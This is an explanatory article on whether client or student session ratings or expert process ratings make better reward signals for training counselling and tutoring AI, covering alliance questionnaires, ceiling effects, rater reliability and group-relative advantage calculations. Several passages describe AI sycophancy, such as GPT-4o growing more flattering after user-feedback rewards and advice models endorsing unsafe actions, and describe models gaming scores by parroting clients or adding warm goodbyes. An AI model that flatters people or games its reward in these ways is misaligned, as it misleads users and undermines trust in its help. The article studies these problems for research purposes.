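# Client and student session ratings versus expert process ratings as training signals for AI

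## Two ways to score a session, and how a score becomes a reward

Language models now act as counsellors and tutors, and developers train them to do the work better. Developers can check a model's answers in arithmetic or code, but counselling and teaching have no set of correct answers to check against, so they need a score for the session itself. The score can come from the recipient, the person the session is for, such as a therapy client, a student or a chatbot's user. Recipients can fill in a session measure, a short questionnaire about one session. The score can also be an expert process rating, for which a trained judge reads or watches the session and marks how the counsellor or teacher conducted it against a written scale. Psychologists have used both on human therapists for decades, and AI developers are now using them too.

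### One session, two marks

Ruth, an invented client, tells her counsellor in her fifth session that she will resign on Friday, with no other job lined up, because her manager has again promoted someone else. The counsellor asks what she thinks the following Monday will be like. He reminds her that she left two earlier jobs the same way, and that in the first session she called this the habit she wanted to break. Ruth says she had hoped he would be glad for her. He says he can hear how badly she wants to leave, and asks whether she would wait a week before handing in her resignation letter and note each evening what set off the urge to quit. She agrees, without much warmth, and the session ends.

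Ruth gives the session 5 out of 10. She had wanted to work out what to say to her manager, but they barely discussed it, and she felt corrected when she wanted company. A supervisor who watches the recording gives it 5 out of 6. The counsellor connected the plan to a goal Ruth had set herself, asked questions where he might have lectured, and left her with something to do. The supervisor takes off one point because he was slow to acknowledge her disappointment.

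Ruth and the supervisor have both scored the session carefully. Ruth reports what the hour was like and whether it gave her what she came for, which nobody else can do. The supervisor compares the counsellor's conduct with a standard of good practice that Ruth has no reason to know, but cannot tell whether Ruth spent the journey home thinking about the question or composing the letter.

Real sessions show similar gaps. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 793 text-based sessions between professional counsellors and 82 clients on a Chinese counselling platform. After a session, client and counsellor each filled in a version of the same 12-item questionnaire, with almost identical wording. The counsellors' ratings correlated only weakly with their clients', at between .22 and .30 (1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, and 0 none). These counsellors were rating their own sessions,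 so the result is limited evidence about outside experts, but it does show that two people can rate the same session differently on the same items. A client's low rating can also reflect more than hurt feelings. One client gave a low rating for understanding what to change, and had said during the session that they still did not know what to do and that the time had not been worth the cost. An observer who admired the counsellor's patient listening might have missed that.

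Both of Ruth's marks concern process, which is what happens between the two people during the session. Outcome is the change the session is meant to produce, such as fewer symptoms or more learning. Neither mark measures an outcome, such as whether Ruth is less miserable in six months.

### What a client can judge: the working alliance

Many session measures go back to the psychologist Edward Bordin's idea of the working alliance. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979), Bordin proposed that the alliance between a person seeking change and a person offering to help is one of the keys to change, and possibly the key. He took the concept from psychoanalysis and restated it in terms of goals, tasks and bonds so that it would fit any form of therapy.

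Agreement on goals means that therapist and client agree on what the work is for. Bordin pointed out that a client may have good reason not to agree. Psychoanalytic treatment assumes that patients' own ways of thinking and acting cause much of their distress, and someone who cannot afford to eat has little use for the goal of changing them. Tasks are what each person does to reach the goal. A psychoanalytic patient says whatever comes to mind, while a client in behaviour therapy might count how often an action occurs and note the circumstances. Bordin expected a task to help only to the extent that the therapist could link it vividly to the client's own sense of what was wrong. The bond is the trust and attachment between therapist and client. It varies in kind as well as in strength, since a therapist who hands over a form for daily records builds a different bond from one who shares personal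 feelings.

On this account, an alliance score measures more than satisfaction. Ruth could rate the bond low and the goal high because the counsellor held to something she had asked for. She could also rate the goal low if she has changed her mind since the first session about what she wants from counselling. The supervisor would then have credited the counsellor for keeping to a goal that Ruth has dropped, and Ruth's rating would be the better evidence.

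Bordin thought the idea would also apply to students and teachers, and he interpreted students' demands for "relevance" as a search for the same link between goal and task. A student whose tutor won't give the answer is in much the same position as Ruth. Bordin also proposed that a therapy's effectiveness depends in part, if not entirely, on the strength of the alliance, but conceded that there was little direct evidence for this yet.

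### Reliability and predictive validity

To test a claim like Bordin's, researchers need to know how steady a score is and what it predicts. The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing specialists, defines reliability as the degree to which scores stay consistent when someone repeats the measurement. Reliability between human raters has two forms, agreement and consistency, which are easy to confuse. Two supervisors agree if they give the same marks, and they are consistent if they put the sessions in the same order, even if one of them always marks a point lower.

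NCME defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Each new use needs its own evidence, so a questionnaire that works well for warning therapists that a client may drop out is not necessarily a good target for training a model. Predictive validity, one part of this, is how accurately a score predicts a result measured later. An unreliable score cannot predict much, because its random part is unrelated to that result. A reliable score can also predict poorly. Two supervisors could agree perfectly about a counsellor's punctuality even if punctuality did not predict whether clients improve.

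Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation (r). Suppose a rating correlates .25 with later improvement. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) found a correlation close to that for the alliance when they pooled 295 samples in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*. A correlation of .25 means the rating accounts for about 6% of the variance in outcome (.25 squared is .0625), where variance is the average squared distance of clients' results from the mean. The other 94% comes from everything else, including how ill people were at the start, what happened to them outside the sessions, and measurement error. Using the rating to predict a single client's outcome would reduce the typical error by only about 3%.

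A correlation of .25 between session rating and outcome explains only about 6% of the variance in outcome, but Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that squaring a correlation misleads people. They borrow an example in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice the nickel, and its correlation with the payoff (.89) is twice the nickel's (.45). Squaring the correlations gives 80% and 20%, which makes the dime look four times as important. Funder and Ozer prefer to translate a correlation into counts of people. If we split clients at the median on both rating and outcome, r = .25 means that about 58 of every 100 with higher ratings end up in the better half for outcome, against about 42 of every 100 with lower ratings. (A better-known version of this calculation, for variables that really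 have only two values, gives roughly 62 and 38.) A correlation of this size can help a clinic decide which clients to worry about, but many highly rated sessions will still have done little good.

### How a score trains a model

The reward is the number that a model is trained to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. For counselling, the developer can rate a whole conversation. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had a model hold several ten-turn sessions with the same simulated patient, gave each session one number, and shifted the model towards the sessions with higher numbers.

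They used a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets out for a model that solves mathematics problems, group relative policy optimization. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model in training counsels Ruth four times from the same starting point, and both she and the supervisor score all four sessions. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely the group's scores spread. A positive advantage for a session makes what the model wrote in it more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable.

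| What the counsellor does | Ruth's mark (0–10) | Advantage | Supervisor's mark (0–6) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 9 | +1.10 | 2 | −0.82 |
| Praises the plan, then asks about her savings | 8 | +0.73 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Questions the plan, as in the session above | 5 | −0.37 | 5 | +1.63 |
| Tells her the plan is a mistake | 2 | −1.46 | 2 | −0.82 |

Ruth's marks average 6 with a standard deviation of 2.74, so the first session's advantage is (9 − 6) / 2.74, or 1.10. The supervisor's average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.22. Training on either set of marks steers the model away from telling Ruth flatly that she is wrong, but Ruth's marks steer it towards praise and the supervisor's towards asking questions.

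Because the formula subtracts the group's mean, a rater who marks everything a point too low does no harm, provided the same rater marks the whole group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when most attempts in a group get the same score, the advantages shrink towards zero and the group contributes almost nothing to training, however bad the attempts were. If most clients tick the top box whatever happens, a developer therefore has little to train on. The formula also magnifies small differences. Two sessions marked 9.0 and 9.1 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as sessions marked 2 and 9 would, so a small marking error can affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

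In the simplest version, which *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every word the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage. A good score therefore reinforces a clumsy remark along with a useful question. An expert process rating given as one number at the end of a session also counts as outcome supervision in this sense, although it doesn't measure a clinical outcome. Training repeats the adjustment over thousands of groups, so random errors in the scores tend to cancel, while a consistent bias adds up.

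Thousands of groups also require far more sessions than real clients could attend or supervisors could score, so developers use models as stand-ins. A simulated recipient is a language model that plays the client or student. Huang and colleagues chose simulated patients partly for ethical reasons, since training on real ones would repeatedly expose them to a counsellor that is not yet good. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to give the score a human rater would give. A reward model is any model that supplies the reward during training, usually one trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new session. Each stand-in makes its own errors, which training can reinforce as readily as good counselling.

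### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The first row of the table is a small example. Language models are often sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts a finding by Cheng and colleagues that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Rewards based on recipients' ratings seem an obvious cause, since people often enjoy agreement. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI thinks the new signal probably contributed.

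Sycophancy can also start before a model is trained on preferred and rejected responses. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before that training were already at least 92% of their scores after it, and the training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The finding weakens the idea that human preferences are the main source of the problem. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded a model, session after session, based on marks from people like Ruth, who have a stake in the answer.

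A developer needs to know which score, when maximised, leaves recipients better off. This is harder to establish than which score best predicts outcome. The correlations between scores and outcomes come from sessions in which human therapists and teachers were mostly trying to help, and no one was adjusting every sentence to raise the score. Training favours whatever raises the score, including kinds of session that no study of human therapists has sampled.

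## How clients and students rate a session

Ruth's rating of 5 out of 10 summarized a whole hour in one number. Clients in clinics and studies usually answer several questions, and what we learn about a session from their answers depends on the questions.

### Questionnaires for therapy clients

The Working Alliance Inventory, Short Revised (WAI-SR) closely follows Bordin's account of the alliance, with four items each on goals, tasks and the bond. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, gives an example of each. For goals, clients rate how often they and the therapist work together on setting them. For tasks, they rate how often what they do in therapy gives them new ways of looking at their problem, and for the bond, how often they feel that the therapist appreciates them. The answers are 1 (seldom), 2 (sometimes), 3 (fairly often), 4 (very often) and 5 (always). The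 score is the mean of all 12 answers, or of four answers for a single subscale. Therapists have a parallel version. These ratings suit people who have met several times, because after a first conversation it is hard to know what "very often" would refer to.

The Session Rating Scale is much shorter. The client marks four 10 cm lines to rate the relationship, the goals, the therapist's approach and the session overall. (In Fraser (2025), *Racial Imposter Syndrome and Music Performance Anxiety*, the fourth line covers the client's overall confidence that the therapy and the therapist will help.) Each line is scored from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 40. The scale is brief because therapists had resisted longer alliance questionnaires. According to Fraser, a review of 12 studies found that scores on the four lines are closely related, but that clients' scores on two occasions correlate only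 between .54 and .70. Some of the difference between occasions is error, and some must be real change in how client and therapist are getting on.

Clients often fill in the Session Rating Scale in front of the therapist. In the trial reported in *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, clients completed it at the end of every session and discussed it with the clinician right away. If a rating suggested reticence or dissatisfaction, the clinician asked about it, and they either dealt with the complaint then or set aside time at the next session. This is a sensible way to keep clients from leaving treatment, but it also means that clients know the clinician is about to read their ratings.

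Řiháček, Elliott and colleagues (2023) based the *Session Reactions Scale-3* on what clients had described as important in their sessions. The brief version has 14 rated items and one open question, and is meant to take clients no more than two minutes. Clients rate each reaction to their most recent session from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The table gives the average answers of 265 clients.

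| Reaction to the session | Kind | Mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understood, supported or reassured | Helpful | 4.03 |
| Felt personally invested | Helpful | 3.77 |
| Accepted themselves or their situation | Helpful | 3.63 |
| Became clearer about problems or goals | Helpful | 3.57 |
| Improved skills or learned strategies | Helpful | 3.45 |
| Felt empowered, hopeful or positive about themselves | Helpful | 3.27 |
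| Felt relieved or less burdened | Helpful | 3.21 |
| Realised something new | Helpful | 3.12 |
| Felt positive or hopeful about another person | Helpful | 3.08 |
| Felt more distant from certain feelings, thoughts or memories | Unclear | 2.42 |
| Felt stuck, blocked or unable to progress | Hindering | 1.96 |
| Felt uncomfortable | Hindering | 1.73 |
| Lacked direction or guidance | Hindering | 1.51 |
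| Felt worse | Hindering | 1.34 |

The separate items would suit Ruth, who might well have left her session clearer about her habit of quitting but uncomfortable with the plan. Averaging the two ratings would hide this. *Monitoring session reactions in psychotherapy practice*, which tested the Czech and Slovak versions of the scale, describes it as one to read mainly item by item, although it also yields totals.

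Clients are reluctant to report hindering reactions, or have few to report. Řiháček and colleagues softened the wording of the items on these reactions because clients had scored them so low on an earlier version. They changed pressure and manipulation, for example, to discomfort with what the therapist was suggesting. Even so, at least half of the 265 clients gave "felt worse" the lowest possible score. The researchers did not consider this a severe problem, and an occasional 3 on that item is still informative to a therapist. But the item would seldom vary across the thousands of sessions a developer might want to compare.

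The Session Reactions Scale and the Session Rating Scale share their initials, and AI researchers have already confused them. In *PSY-STEP*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model and reported its results on what they call the Session Rating Scale. But they cite Řiháček and describe 14 items with separate helpful and hindering scores, so the scale they used is the Session Reactions Scale. A reader who relied on the name would think the model had improved the alliance, when the scores cover a broader set of reactions. GPT-4o played the clients and produced the ratings, so no real client filled in the form.

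### Questionnaires for students

Schools usually want to know about a teacher's ordinary lessons, so they ask the whole class about a typical day. One of the most widely used surveys is Tripod, which the Harvard researcher Ronald Ferguson developed. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a research partnership with funding from the Gates Foundation, studied it in American schools. The MET project's *Asking Students about Teaching* (2012) lists its items under seven headings, the "7 Cs":

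- **Care:** the teacher seems to know when something is bothering a student.
- **Control:** classmates behave as the teacher wants, and the class doesn't waste time.
- **Clarify:** the teacher finds another way to explain something a student hasn't understood.
- **Challenge:** the teacher doesn't let students give up when the work gets hard.
- **Captivate:** lessons are interesting and hold the student's attention.
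- **Confer:** the teacher wants students to share their thoughts and respects their ideas.
- **Consolidate:** the teacher sums up each day's learning and comments helpfully on students' work.

Secondary students rate about 36 such statements from 1 (totally untrue) to 5 (totally true), while the youngest children answer yes, maybe or no. Negative statements, such as one about getting bored, are scored in reverse. The MET researchers ranked teachers by the share of favourable answers under each heading. Schools give the survey once or twice a year, usually after students have had the teacher for at least several weeks. In university end-of-course evaluations, students typically rate the course and the instructor over a whole term.

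Tripod's designers tried to keep it from measuring popularity. Students report what the teacher does, so a student who dislikes being pushed can still agree that the teacher won't let students give up. A tutor who withholds an answer until the student has tried the problem could therefore score well under Challenge and poorly under Captivate. Students also have less reason to be polite than a client who hands a form to a therapist. In the MET study, they peeled their names off the paper forms and sealed the forms in opaque envelopes, and the teacher saw only results for the class. Averaging over a class also reduces the effect of one student's grudge, but this doesn't help a tutor with only one student.

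The survey would need changes before it could score an AI tutor. Nearly all the Control items are about other students' behaviour, and no item in the survey is about a particular lesson. The MET project also expected problems if schools attached consequences to the results, since teachers might become more lenient, knowingly or not, to get better ratings. The same could happen in training, where every score affects how the AI tutor later behaves.

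### Why so many scores are high

Clients and students tend to rate sessions highly, and clients do so especially often when rating the alliance. Researchers call it a ceiling effect when scores cluster near the top of a scale. In *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, Meier (2022) looked for one among people who had little choice about which counsellor they saw. The data came from a study of drug treatment for people on parole in six American cities. Of the 616 parolees in the database, 316 had completed a seven-item questionnaire about their alliance with their counsellor.

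The parolees' mean score for their counsellors was 27.12 out of a possible 35. That is 1.32 standard deviations below the maximum, compared with about three in a bell-shaped distribution. A quarter of the parolees gave a total of exactly 28, the sum of seven 4s, and another 13% gave the maximum. In all, 44% gave the same answer to every item about their counsellor. They rated their parole officers almost as highly, with a mean of 26.89. Meier and a colleague, Thomas Feeley, had also found moderate to large ceiling effects across several alliance questionnaires in an earlier analysis of 92 estimates from 37 studies with 6,439 participants.

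One possible explanation is that the scale's range is too limited. If "always" is the highest answer available, content and devoted clients will both choose it and receive the same score. Meier and Feeley preferred the explanation that the scores reflect how alliances form. In their view, many clients come to regard the relationship as established early in therapy, instead of building trust gradually. From then on, these clients would give similar answers to questions about goals, tasks and bond because they are reporting one overall experience.

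In support of the second explanation, Meier points out that the parolees did not answer everything this way. Only 10% gave a single answer throughout a scale about their drug problems, and 17% did so on a scale about low mood and temper. This makes general carelessness unlikely, but those scales had 13 and eight items and covered more varied matters, so identical answers were less likely to begin with. Fraser's client, a musician with performance anxiety, marked 8 on all four lines of the Session Rating Scale after her first session. She had also marked 6 on all four lines of a companion scale about her life outside therapy, and her alliance with the therapist could not explain that uniformity. This is only one client, but some people may answer short forms that way.

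Clients may also give high ratings out of politeness. Reese and colleagues (2013) tested this by checking whether clients who tend to give socially desirable answers also rate the alliance more highly, and Meier reports that neither they nor a later team found a significant correlation. Meier adds that a general wish to look good should also have affected the parolees' answers about drugs and mood. Neither argument rules out politeness towards a particular person. A parolee could be frank about drugs and still hesitate to criticise an officer who might hear of it, and Meier allows that some may have doubted that their answers were confidential. Řiháček and colleagues cite research in which clients deferred to their therapists and kept some reactions to themselves. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore good evidence against only one version of the politeness explanation, that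 flattering answers come from a certain type of person.

Finer distinctions at the top of the scale should make the score more sensitive if the scale is at fault. But if most satisfied clients really have crossed the same threshold, better wording will not reveal differences among them.

### How much of a score belongs to the session

The parolees' ratings of their counsellors correlated .60 with their ratings of their parole officers. The counsellors and officers were different people doing different jobs, so part of each score probably came from the parolee giving it. With repeated ratings, researchers can estimate how much of a score stays the same from one session to the next.

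Rilveria followed 54 client–therapist pairs in Metro Manila over eight to ten sessions. After each one the client completed the WAI-SR and a three-item measure of session quality, which covered whether the session was helpful, whether it was valuable and how effective it was overall. Rilveria then divided the variation in each score into two parts and calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between pairs / (variance between pairs + variance within pairs)

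An ICC near 1 means that scores differ between client-therapist pairs but hardly change from session to session within a pair. If it is near 0, almost all the variation is between sessions within pairs. Some other statistics called ICCs measure agreement between raters, but this one does not measure whether client and therapist agreed.

The ICC was .83 for clients' alliance ratings and .12 for their ratings of session quality, so alliance ratings varied mostly between pairs, while session-quality ratings varied mostly from session to session within a pair. Given the overall spread of the scores, the standard deviation of alliance ratings on the five-point scale was about 0.7 points between pairs and 0.3 within them. For session quality, it was roughly 0.4 between pairs and 1.1 within them.

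That makes session quality look like the better score for a single conversation, but variation within pairs includes error as well as real differences between sessions. If a client gave a lower rating because of a bad day at work, it would count as a change in the session. When clients rated the alliance higher than usual, they also rated session quality that day barely higher (r = .06). Clients and their therapists hardly agreed on which sessions were good (r = .02).

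Each therapist in the study had only one client, so nobody can tell whether a pair's high alliance score came from a generous client, a skilled therapist or a good match. Comparisons of scores from different people therefore need care. Suppose a developer gives one version of a counselling model to 50 clients and another version to a different 50, then compares their average WAI-SR scores. With the spread that Rilveria found, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.15 points even if the two versions were equally good. If the same 50 clients rated both versions, the standard error could fall to about 0.06, provided that the stable differences in scores come from the clients and not from the match. NovoPsych, which supplies the Session Reactions Scale to therapists, similarly advises them to watch how a client's pattern changes and not to rely on absolute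 scores.

Simulated clients show the same problem on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated clients different attitudes to counselling. Before the final stage of training, their model averaged 3.88 for helpful reactions with engaged clients and 3.48 with resistant ones, a difference of 0.40. The final stage, in which the model learned from preferred and rejected responses, raised its overall average by 0.02, from 3.66 to 3.68. Lee and colleagues tested on a fixed set of client profiles, so their comparison between models is fair. But a developer who collected ratings from whichever users happened to reply could easily mistake a friendlier group of users for a better model.

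### When the questions do not fit

Clients and students can also leave questions unanswered. Clients in Rilveria's study left 13% of their forms incomplete or missing, for ordinary reasons such as forgetting to return them.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained on interviews with simulated patients. The reward came from an LLM judge with a clinical rubric, not from patients' ratings. The researchers compared the trained model with the original in 120 text consultations. Psychiatrists played the patients, and each acted out the same case with both models without knowing which was which. They filled in the WAI-SR and three other questionnaires right after each consultation, and other psychiatrists later scored the transcripts.

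In 50 of the 120 consultations, the psychiatrist playing the patient marked every item of the WAI-SR as not applicable. The psychiatrists' written comments suggest they saw no point in rating agreement on the goals of therapy after a single diagnostic interview. Tiredness is an unlikely reason, because the WAI-SR came first and they completed the later questionnaires at high rates. Only 21 of the 60 pairs of consultations had usable alliance scores for both models, and the scores were nearly the same, at 2.45 for the trained model and 2.48 for the original.

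The other questionnaires did show a difference. On an 11-item checklist of things a clinician should do, such as encouraging the patient to take part, the psychiatrists playing patients gave the trained model 82.0% and the original 65.2%. They also rated the trained model higher for empathy. The psychiatrists who scored the transcripts preferred the trained model in 46 of the 60 pairs. The WAI-SR alone would have given a developer no ratings for two-fifths of the conversations and no sign of improvement in the rest, although with so few pairs it could have missed a real difference in alliance.

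Real patients might have responded differently from psychiatrists, who know what an alliance questionnaire is for. A patient might have ticked "often" and moved on, producing complete data with little meaning. Either way, a scale designed for a course of therapy may not fit a single conversation, which is how people often use chatbots. Questions about the most recent session are a more natural choice, but the evidence for them also comes mainly from longer treatment. Only 3.4% of the clients who tested the brief Session Reactions Scale had attended just one session.

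### What happens when nearly every score is high

These weaknesses matter more in training than in a clinic. A therapist who sees totals of 39 and 40 on the Session Rating Scale will rightly treat them as the same result. The group-relative method described earlier does not. Suppose a model holds four sessions with the same simulated client, who scores them 39, 39, 39 and 40 out of 40. The mean is 39.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the advantages are:

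- (39 − 39.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the first three sessions
- (40 − 39.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for the fourth

Scores of 10, 10, 10 and 40 would give the same advantages as scores of 39.0, 39.0, 39.0 and 39.1, even though three sessions in the first set would have gone badly. In the second set, the whole update depends on one pencil mark being a millimetre further along a line. If that extra millimetre had been in the first session's rating instead, training would have reinforced the first session and discouraged the fourth.

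After the method subtracts the client's general generosity, only the small part of the score that varies between sessions remains, including the effect of any trivial preference the client has. If a warm goodbye reliably adds a millimetre to the score, then when four sessions would otherwise have tied, training reinforces the one with the warm goodbye at full strength.

A developer can reduce the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages for ratings of 39, 39, 39 and 40 then shrink to −0.25 and +0.75, compared with −7.5 and +22.5 for 10, 10, 10 and 40. The drawback is that the model then learns very little from satisfied clients, who are the majority on most alliance questionnaires.

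## How experts rate a session, and how far they agree

Expert raters often disagree widely about the same session, even though they work from a manual that describes what earns each score and usually practise with other raters first. This guidance and practice should make their ratings more consistent than those of clients, who have to decide for themselves what "very often" means when they fill in the WAI-SR.

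### From recording to score

The trial reported in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* rated sessions in a typical way. It tested a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Therapists recorded their sessions if the patient agreed, and the researchers drew one recording in five at random. Five raters, each with ten hours of training on the rating and treatment manuals, scored 13 items from 0 to 6. To check agreement, two raters scored the same 13 recordings, and their reliability was .77. This is also an ICC, but here it means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than from differences between raters or from error.

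Other projects train their raters for much longer. In *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, coders had 120 hours of initial training. The raters in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* practised on standard recordings that came with scores, then met monthly to rate and discuss a session.

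Ideally, raters are also blind to anything that might sway them. The two outside consultants in *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* did not know what training a practitioner had received, or whether a recording was made before or after it. The Swedish coders knew which group each practitioner belonged to, so they could have heard improvement because they expected it.

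Few sessions are scored by a second rater. In *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, raters scored 251 of 2,269 available sessions, and an independent expert scored 30 of those again. Reliability figures often come from samples of about 30 sessions.

### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The best-known rating form for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), also called the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, wrote its manual in 1980. A rater scores 11 skills from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66, and clinical trials conventionally treat 40 as the pass mark. Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) describes the even-numbered scores, and raters use odd numbers when a session falls between two descriptions.

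| Skill | A therapist who scores 0 | A therapist who scores 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Sets none | Agrees on problems that fit the time, ranks them and keeps to them |
| Feedback | Never asks how the patient took the session | Draws out spoken and unspoken reactions throughout |
| Understanding | Keeps missing what the patient plainly says | Grasps the patient's view thoroughly and conveys it |
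| Interpersonal effectiveness | Is hostile or demeaning | Is warm, genuine and professional in a way that suits this patient |
| Collaboration | Makes no attempt at it | Gives the patient an active part, for example by offering choices |
| Pacing | Lets the session drift | Tactfully limits digressions |
| Guided discovery | Debates, lectures or cross-examines | Asks questions that let patients reach their own conclusions |
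| Key thoughts or behaviours | Draws out nothing specific | Works on those most relevant to the problem |
| Strategy for change | Chooses no CBT techniques | Follows a promising plan with the most suitable techniques |
| Use of techniques | Applies none | Applies them with great skill |
| Homework | Sets none relevant to cognitive therapy | Reviews the last assignment and tailors the next |

The supervisor gave Ruth's session 5 out of 6 overall, but the CTRS would score each skill separately. The counsellor would do well on guided discovery, because he asked Ruth what Monday would be like, and on homework, because he gave her a task that fitted her habit of quitting. He would do badly on agenda, because they barely discussed the conversation with her manager that she had come to prepare for. He would also lose points on feedback, because he never asked what she made of the session. An expert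 form can therefore capture some of the complaints behind Ruth's 5 out of 10.

Separate items only help if raters score them separately. Young and Beck thought the most serious problem among raters was the halo effect, in which someone who thinks well of a therapist marks every item high. They advised raters to list good and bad points while listening instead of forming one overall impression. They also told raters that, when scoring strategy and technique, they should ignore whether the patient changed. These items therefore measure process, and a skilful therapist can get full marks on them even if the patient wasn't helped.

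### Counting what the counsellor says

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people voice their own reasons for a change, such as drinking less. Counsellors call these reasons change talk, and call arguments for staying the same sustain talk. The standard form for rating the counsellor is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which combines overall scores with counts of different kinds of remarks the counsellor made.

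A coder usually listens to a 20-minute stretch of the session. The coders in *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation*, who used an older version, listened to it once without a break to form the overall scores, and a second time to sort the counsellor's utterances into categories and count them.

*The MIPAM trial* describes the current version as having four overall scores from 1 to 5: cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. This version also includes counts of ten counsellor behaviours, including questions, attempts to persuade, and reflections, in which the counsellor says back what the client has said. A simple reflection more or less repeats the client, while a complex one adds something the client meant but didn't say. The MIPAM researchers considered counsellors proficient if their median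 overall score was 4 and they used more reflections than questions.

Suppose a counsellor asks ten questions and makes 12 reflections, of which three are complex. The ratio of reflections to questions is 1.2, which passes. But only 25% of the reflections are complex, so the counsellor has mostly been repeating the client. A model that learned to raise the ratio could also end up mostly repeating the client.

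Coders can find it easier to agree on the counts than on the overall scores. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* dropped all five overall scores from its version of the form because raters agreed so poorly on them. It kept the counts, which were more reliable, but this left it without any overall judgement of how well the counsellor had understood people.

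### Rating a lesson

Two of the most widely used systems for observing teachers are the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) and the Framework for Teaching. In CLASS, developed by Robert Pianta and colleagues, an observer watches a lesson for 15 or 20 minutes, stops to score about ten aspects of it from 1 to 7, and then repeats the cycle. The scores cover emotional support, classroom organization and instructional support.

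Charlotte Danielson's Framework for Teaching rates teachers on 22 components in four domains, from unsatisfactory to distinguished. An observer in the classroom can score only two of the domains, the classroom environment and instruction. The other two, planning and professional responsibilities, need other evidence, such as lesson plans. On questioning, a teacher who mostly asks for quick recall scores low, and the top level requires students to raise their own questions. A tutor who explains everything clearly to a silent student might therefore please the student but score poorly.

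### Adherence, competence and the relationship

Experts may be judging a therapist's adherence, the therapist's competence, or the quality of the relationship with the client. Rayson, Waddington and Hare (2022), in *The quality of research exploring in-session measures of CBT competence*, define adherence as how closely a therapist follows the therapy's model or manual, and competence as how skilfully the therapist delivers it. The quality of the relationship overlaps with what clients rate on alliance questionnaires.

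Some researchers rate adherence (whether the therapist used the recommended techniques) separately from competence (how well the therapist used them). In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, raters gave one score for adherence and 16 for competence. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* tested competence in a role-play. Every therapist treated an actor playing the same invented patient with panic disorder and depression, so none could score well just by having an easy client. Simulated clients offer AI developers the same advantage, although a therapist who does well with an actor may do less well with patients.

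The CTRS adds all three together, so a total of 40 could come from a warm therapist with weak technique or from one with expert technique whom patients find cold.

Experts seem to agree least about the therapeutic relationship. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a test of a related CBT scale, found particularly low agreement on items about it, although only 29 sessions had scores from both raters. Young and Beck had also found that "understanding" was one of the hardest CTRS items to agree on. Gordon (2006) notes in *A Comparison of Two Versions of the Cognitive Therapy Scale* that the revised scale, the CTS-R, dropped that item. The client is in a better position than an expert to judge whether the therapist understood them.

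### How far careful raters agree

Vallis and colleagues (1986) found a reliability of .59 for the original CTRS, but Rayson and colleagues point out that this figure comes from only ten sessions. Later results vary so much that it is hard to quote one number for the scale. Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019), in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, cite a review of 20 studies with reliabilities from .40 to .98 and a median of .65.

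Much of the variation seems to depend on whether the raters have worked together. In one trial that Roth and colleagues describe, all the raters were prominent CBT trainers. Agreement among those from the research team reached .94, but it fell to .47 when the researchers added an outside expert. Raters who discuss their disagreements learn to score alike, but a second team could do the same and settle on different scores.

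Gordon studied an ordinary training course in which two markers independently scored recordings from 26 trainees. Reliability on the CTS-R was .38. One trainee received 21 out of 72 points from one marker and 48 from the other, a clear fail and a clear pass if the pass mark were half the points. On the ten recordings where both markers had attended a half-day workshop on the scale, reliability was .76. The workshop may have helped, but with so few recordings the true figure could be anywhere from about .33 to .94.

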